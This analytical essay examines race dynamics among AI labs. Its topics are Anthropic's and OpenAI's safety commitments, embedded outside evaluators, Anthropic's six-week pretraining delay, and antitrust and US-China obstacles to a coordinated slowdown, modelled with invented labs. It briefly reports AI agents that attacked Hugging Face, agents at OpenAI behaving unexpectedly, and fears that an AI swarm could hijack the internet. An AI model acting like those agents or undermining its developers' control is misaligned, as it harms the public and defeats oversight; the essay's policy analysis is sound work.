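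Anthropic later changed its commitments. In its 2023 policy, it promised to define the fourth level of danger by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, although its policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that the new one did define which abilities would put a model in the fourth level. If other companies follow Anthropic's example when it makes a promise, they may also follow it when it loosens one.

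Anthropic also hopes that other developers will take inspiration from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, and publish their own. But it can revise these goals, and in May 2026 it moved one security deadline from that month to September to free staff for other security work. A rival could therefore publish such a list without slowing down much.

### Promises that depend on rivals

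Some safety policies also let a company lower its standards when a competitor is careless. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic's own release would add little to a danger another developer had already created. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy and dropped its unilateral pledge to pause.

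This reasoning makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If Cedar's model will help anyone design a virus, an attacker refused by Alder's model can use Cedar's instead. The reasoning makes much less sense for the risk of losing control, because each badly controlled system adds to the danger whatever the others do.

A clause like this might also discourage carelessness. If Cedar expects Alder to loosen its safeguards in reply, Cedar gains less by loosening its own first. But this works only if Cedar is careless because of competition. If Cedar doesn't believe in the danger, it will release its system anyway, and every lab with such a clause may then lower its standards, though not as far as Cedar's.

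Anthropic doesn't always relax when its rivals do. Amodei intends to keep its biological filters strict, for example.

### Evaluators inside the labs

A more recent test is Amodei's commitment in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. According to the news site Infobae, they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could speak directly to employees and publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

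Altman pledged the same kind of access on the same day, 12 September. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't outline any specific policy.

Both labs then had to negotiate the details. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part as investigating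 whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Period | Ongoing, as Amodei promised | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
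| Conversations with staff | Direct access, as Amodei promised | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees tell it |

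OpenAI's other arrangements are also limited. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired. He had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted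 to walk back. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Anthropic has delivered more of the access it promised evaluators than OpenAI has, but mainly to one evaluator. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Both labs also choose who evaluates them. Mowshowitz thinks neither lab has delivered the full access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

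OpenAI had reasons besides Anthropic's example to let evaluators in. It had allowed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack before Amodei made his offer. On 29 September it joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord calls for outside auditors and evaluators (NDTV Profit, *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'*, 2026). OpenAI cited the accord as one reason for the November programme (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

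OpenAI would therefore probably have let in some evaluators even without Amodei's essay. The essay's clearest effect was on the standard people now apply. Amodei suggested treating evaluators like employees before Altman promised to do so, and Von Arx and Korbak both criticise OpenAI for not doing it.

Infobae raises a different objection, that being watched doesn't slow a lab down. Anthropic made only the first step of Amodei's plan unconditional. The steps that would limit the pace of development depend on competitors and governments. Until they act, the company can keep training at the pace of the race while outsiders watch.

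### Does influence require first place?

Calvin complained about a comment he said Anthropic made after the White House accord: "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. In his reply, Amodei defended a milder claim, that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. He added in a footnote to his November essay that they still work for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

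These statements are compatible if "at the frontier" includes a close second. Mowshowitz concludes from the footnote that Anthropic could lead by example from second or joint first place. Amodei's own written position does not rule this out, although the comment Calvin objected to would.

The history of safety policies supports the weaker claim. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of Claude, and Anthropic didn't claim to have overtaken it until March 2024. Anthropic's most successful example of influencing rivals therefore came when it was behind. By September 2026 the two companies were close to level, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day but then delivered less. Two cases are too few to show how much a lab's rank matters, but neither suggests that a lab must be first to have influence.

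A lab's lead may still make its rivals more careful. Competitors can blame a struggling company's troubles on its precautions, but they can't say that about the market leader. Lawmakers may also find a rule more practical if the most successful company already follows it. But a clear lead could also make the others less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams cut their precautions most. A lab that fears being left behind may not want to copy precautions that slow it down.

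Mowshowitz's larger objection, that Anthropic's example also draws rivals into a faster race, is plausible. Rivals can see Anthropic's new models and orders for computing power as well as its safety policies. The models and orders are probably harder to ignore, because a lab that falls behind on capability soon loses customers. OpenAI seems to have been reacting to Anthropic's progress when it hurried to release ChatGPT and, four years later, to find investors before Anthropic's listing.

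Amodei's defence is that developers' choices can reduce the risks of AI to a very low level, so spreading good choices is worth some acceleration. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe. If labs already know roughly what to do and only need to do it well, a leader that spreads good practice can make up for some lost time. If nobody yet knows how to control very powerful systems, the lost time matters more, because researchers need it to find methods worth copying.

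Rivals have copied written policies and, in part, outside evaluation, neither of which slows them down much or greatly reduces their revenue. By Amodei's account, no rival has copied the ban on sales to Chinese-controlled companies, and some compete against Anthropic's strict biological filters. Example alone seems to work best for precautions that sacrifice little speed or revenue. Lawmakers could require every lab to adopt the more demanding ones at once, and Anthropic could support such laws even if it were in second place.

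## When a lab that cares who wins will slow down

Slowing down sets a lab back in the race more than any other precaution, because its rivals gain ground while it waits. A lab that fears those rivals finds it especially hard to slow down alone. But the same fear gives it a reason to slow down if they do too, since a rival that is unlikely to win soon is less alarming.

### How each motive responds to a slower rival

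In the race model, suppose Alder's effort is 0.2 and its discount rate is 0.05, and Cedar cuts its effort from 0.2 to 0.05. Working alone, Cedar would now need twenty years on average instead of five. The table shows how much one unit of each motive adds to Alder's incentive to work harder.

| Motive | Cedar's effort is 0.2 | Cedar's effort is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from winning | 0.56 | 0.33 |
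| Common benefit (B) | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Rival-win harm (D) | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Fear of Cedar winning is now more than three fifths weaker as a reason for Alder to put in effort, because Cedar has become much less likely to win. But the common benefit is a stronger reason than before, because patients now depend mostly on Alder, so speeding up its work brings their drugs forward by more.

If Alder can choose its effort, it slows down too, but how much depends on whether the labs have a D or a B. Two labs that want a profit of 1 and also fear each other, with a D of 1, settle at an effort of 0.366 each. When Cedar drops to 0.05, Alder cuts its effort to 0.207. If the labs have a B of 1 instead of the D, they settle at 0.233 each, so Alder makes a much smaller cut to reach the same 0.207.

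The next table shows what the race is worth to Alder if both labs race as hard as they want, if both slow to 0.05, and if only Alder slows to 0.05. Both labs have the same stakes in each row, and the inputs are the invented ones used earlier.

| What each lab cares about | Both race | Both slow down | Only Alder slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Profit of 1 and B = 1 | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
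| Profit of 1 and D = 1 | −0.31 | −0.03 | −0.69 |

The fearful lab gains most from a joint slowdown and loses most by slowing alone. It should therefore refuse to slow down first but sign a joint agreement, which a lab concerned with patients would resist. If the lab concerned with patients slows alone, Cedar still delivers the drugs, so that lab does slightly better than it would in a joint slowdown.

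In the model, the breakthrough is equally safe at every speed, so delay only hurts patients. If slower work makes a disaster less likely, a lab that cares only about patients also has a reason to slow down. A lab that wants only profit also gains a little from a joint slowdown, because it saves on running costs and keeps its even chance of winning. A chief executive who supports a joint slowdown could therefore have any of the three motives, so his support is weaker evidence of his motive than a willingness to slow down even if his rivals don't.

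### Two promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it if certain conditions were met. A typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with details left to case-by-case agreements. The charter also committed OpenAI to being on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, saying that policy work and advocacy would not be enough. Together, these passages meant that OpenAI would compete for the lead and give way only near the end, if a trustworthy rival was closer to success.

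OpenAI's charter promised that it would slow down alone for a rival it trusted. That promise fits a lab that worries about how its rivals behave, since a careful rival's victory would do little harm. But OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified, and it has not slowed down for any. By 2026 a reader of the charter could reasonably have asked whether Anthropic qualified, since it had the highest grade in the AI Safety Index and its chief executive said that AI had begun to improve itself. OpenAI could have answered that success was still more than two years away, or that Anthropic's values were wrong. By then it also had shareholders, who had not invested to help a competitor.

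The principles that replaced this promise are closer to what the race model predicts. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI would then wait together with its rivals instead of conceding the race to one of them. Altman doesn't specify what would trigger such a wait, so the new passage commits OpenAI to less than the old promise did. Euronews notes that he did promise to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles.

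Anthropic's original scaling policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The condition about a lead almost exactly matches the best strategy for a fearful lab in the model. If Cedar is far behind, Alder can pause without raising Cedar's chance of winning much, but if Cedar is close, the same pause may let it win. In practice, the condition makes a pause unlikely, because the best AI model usually keeps its place for only about seven weeks. A company interested only in profit would have made the same change, and the safety index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges too. So the new policy shows that Anthropic was reluctant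 to slow down alone, but not whether the reason was fear of a careless rival or fear of losing sales.

### The September essay and its answers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

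He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. Current models show many of the faults that researchers want to understand, so he believed an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan followed the pattern in the table, because only its offer of embedded evaluators was unconditional. He argued that coordination on speed would provide the necessary time without taking away the labs' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. A lab that hosts evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it could lose the race by limiting its speed.

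Three other leaders, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quickly supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman gave the most detailed answer, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He wrote that pacing meant accepting slower progress than the labs could otherwise make. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he added. OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable.

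A safety case can delay a training run if the company takes it seriously, so Altman offered more than agreement in principle. But OpenAI, Anthropic and others continued to release advanced models after the public calls to slow down, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

Amodei had also written that labs should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz paraphrases it, warns that the company will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. These positions are in tension, but they are compatible if Anthropic means to reach self-improvement under strict controls and alongside its competitors.

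### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already slowed down unilaterally. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei adds that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

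Anthropic took other steps as well. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it moved more than 100 technical employees away from teams that make its models more capable and run them. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also:

- paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up
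- began setting up computing systems that would protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

Anthropic kept its existing models on sale during the pause. Scripps News notes that the company had been updating its top models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months.

The 14-day wait may matter more in the future. If Anthropic trained a new generation every six months, two extra weeks would take up about 7% of each cycle. If self-improvement shortened the work to one month, the same wait would take up almost a third. A fixed waiting period therefore has the greatest effect when AI is improving fastest, which is when people would have the most trouble checking it. The wait would do little to stop Anthropic from using older models in the meantime.

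Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a lab working at double speed would still make about 77% more progress in a year than it had the year before. The delay gives Anthropic's safety researchers some time but does little to reverse the acceleration that led Amodei to call for pacing.

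OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman wanted the industry to limit how far AI may surpass people, and to raise the limit as safeguards improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The first test would be whether developers could still monitor what their models were doing.

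Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They pointed out that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September even though this hurt its competitive position, but they announced no new delay. Brockman also said in an interview, reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

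### What a delay by one lab can show

Both labs slowed down unilaterally in the autumn of 2026, although the race model suggests that a fearful lab should refuse. One explanation is that a short pause adds little risk of losing while the finish still seems distant. If Cedar would need five years on average to make the breakthrough, it has only a 2.3% chance of doing so during a six-week pause by Alder. If Cedar would need two years, the chance is 5.6%, and if it would need six months, 21%. A lab that pauses now might therefore refuse to pause later, when its models are more dangerous and a pause would do more good.

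The model slightly understates how much an early pause sets a lab back, because it leaves out experience. A real lab that stops for six weeks may stay behind for longer. But Anthropic kept working during its pause. It could prepare for the next training run and use the idle computing power to serve customers.

A lab may also pause because it is worried about its own AI system. OpenAI stopped in September after its agents repeatedly behaved in unexpected ways. In the model, this worry corresponds to a lower W, the value of winning, because a lab that doesn't trust its own system has less to gain from finishing first. OpenAI could have had such doubts without becoming less afraid of its competitors.

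Better security can help a lab win. If a competitor or a foreign government stole Claude's weights, Anthropic would lose much of its lead. The company said that protecting those weights was one of the delay's two main purposes. A lab that cared intensely about who won might well delay training until it could protect the new model from theft. The work on alignment is better evidence of restraint, since it protects people whoever wins.

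Outsiders also have only Anthropic's account of its original schedule. Large training projects often run late, and a company would prefer to attribute a delay to caution. A late project is a less convincing explanation for the transfer of more than 100 employees. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post similarly argued that Anthropic had made several sacrifices and that the six weeks were only one of them. METR's team inside the company could help settle the matter if its members can see when Anthropic planned the run and what it did instead.

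Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. We can't tell why from one day's trading, but the rise weakens the claim that a listed lab can never risk waiting. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Anthropic may have gained something from appearing careful, which makes it harder to estimate how much the delay hurt the company.

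The delay shows that Anthropic could slow down for a few weeks without an agreement, which opponents of pacing might have doubted. But Anthropic might not wait for a year, or wait while a rival was about to overtake it.

### Checking who has slowed down

A slowdown will last only if the other labs join it, and each lab has a reason to cheat. Suppose Alder and Cedar fear each other and have agreed to slow to an effort of 0.05. If Alder secretly returns to its best effort of 0.207, the value of the race to Alder rises from −0.03 to 0.26, while its value to Cedar falls to −0.53. A lab that wanted only profit would gain a little under half as much by breaking the same agreement. The labs that would gain most from a joint slowdown would therefore also gain most by cheating and lose most if the other cheated.

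Labs can see each other's releases but not their training runs. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. It plans to publish its progress in perplexity over time, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. If other labs did the same, each could see roughly how fast the rest were moving. The figures would be comparable only if the labs tested their models on the same text, and a lab could still withhold its best model's results.

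Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the main way to verify a promise about pace. He compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Evaluators could confirm that a lab had not begun a training run, provided they saw records of all the computing power it used, including machines rented from other companies. Until evaluators work inside every leading lab, a lab that slows down has to trust competitors it thinks may be reckless.

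### Competitors who agree to produce less

Antitrust law discourages competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually protect profits at customers' expense. An agreement between AI labs to delay their best models could look much the same. In the race model, two labs that want only profit also gain from slowing down together, so regulators have some reason to be suspicious.

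*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working with competitors on safety could attract regulators' attention. Anthropic had asked regulators which kinds of coordination they would permit. Amodei wrote in September that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman was less worried, and said the labs didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start earning the public's confidence.

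They may have had different kinds of action in mind. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could respond when tests reveal a dangerous ability, describes four arrangements:

1. Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
3. One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
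4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find a dangerous ability.

The paper names antitrust law as an important obstacle. A lab that slows down alone and announces it, as Anthropic did, makes no agreement. That is probably the safest course legally, but it doesn't oblige any rival to follow. The second arrangement would bind the labs more firmly, but it also looks most like a cartel. A legal requirement would avoid this problem because the government would set the limit.

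Amodei asked for such a requirement in his November essay, proposing that American law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The government would also block the training or release of models that passed certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A lab that fears its rivals should welcome these rules if it believes they will bind everyone. Altman's thresholds have a similar purpose, and OpenAI says common standards would keep careful labs from losing ground.

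The United States government has so far refused to slow the race. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump's voluntary accord with the companies asks for less than Amodei wanted. Without a new law or an exemption, the labs can share safety methods and announce their own delays, but they have little protection if they agree on a common pace.

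### The same argument between countries

Trump's reply also expresses concern over who wins, but about countries rather than companies. Amodei shares part of that concern. He calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build AI first. In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he had urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

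The United States and China face incentives similar to those of Alder and Cedar. Each would do better if both slowed down, each would do worst by slowing alone, and each would find it hard to check whether the other had slowed. The concern is also mainly about who controls AI, so better safety tests in Beijing would not remove it.

Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's delay would use up about 12% of a twelve-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead and more of a shorter one. The United States would probably still be ahead after one such delay. But Amodei believes that the labs need an extra year or two to make AI much safer. If China kept its present pace, a slowdown of that length would usually use up the whole lead. His plan therefore works only if China also slows down or the lead grows.

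His answer is to keep the export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic argues in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to not squander it. In the race model, chip controls reduce China's effort, which makes an American slowdown less risky. This is a coherent way to pace development without trusting a rival.

It is much less attractive to China. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and preserve American dominance. A government that believes this has little reason to accept inspectors or slow its own labs. So the controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone but probably make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

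Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* accepts Amodei's view of the danger but argues that rules agreed only among democracies can't contain it. It recommends a United Nations process on how to verify limits on AI, drawing on decades of arms control between countries that distrusted each other. It also recommends an international body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. These proposals address cheating better than chip controls do, but they would take years to negotiate, and Amodei is worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

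Mowshowitz thinks the China objection is weaker than Amodei makes it sound. He believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if American labs stopped. If Chinese developers mostly follow American advances, an American slowdown would slow them too, and a pause would shrink the lead by less than the dates suggest. Nobody can test this without slowing down, and a lab that fears China will tend to assume the opposite, because it has more to lose if it underestimates its rival.

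### Too little, or too convenient

Some critics see pacing as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's listing. He doesn't adopt it, but he calls the timing "impeccable" and notes that two American companies dominated the frontier. A general slowdown would tend to preserve their position. The Global Times made a related charge, accusing Amodei of seeking a regulatory monopoly through his plan.

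It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, because an honest lab and a self-interested one would both support a joint slowdown that kept it in front. Amodei even presented preserving commercial advantage as a merit of his plan. But a company that wanted only publicity would not need to move more than 100 employees or delay its next model. The delay suggests that Anthropic wanted more than publicity, though the evidence is only modest because its shares rose.

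Other critics want the labs to stop altogether. They doubt that anyone knows how to control much more powerful systems, so they see little use in delaying them by a few months. They see Amodei's fear of rivals as part of the problem. In January, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had effectively recommitted to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

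After the November essay, Mowshowitz asked Amodei to answer a question from the blogger Scott Alexander about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. Amodei has given three reasons against a pause. Authoritarian states might get ahead, AI offers great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. He has promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief. A pause that included everyone would remove only the first reason. If Amodei would then agree to stop, fear of who wins keeps Anthropic in the race. Otherwise, Anthropic would continue even without a rival to fear, because of the benefits and because he trusts his company to build AI safely.
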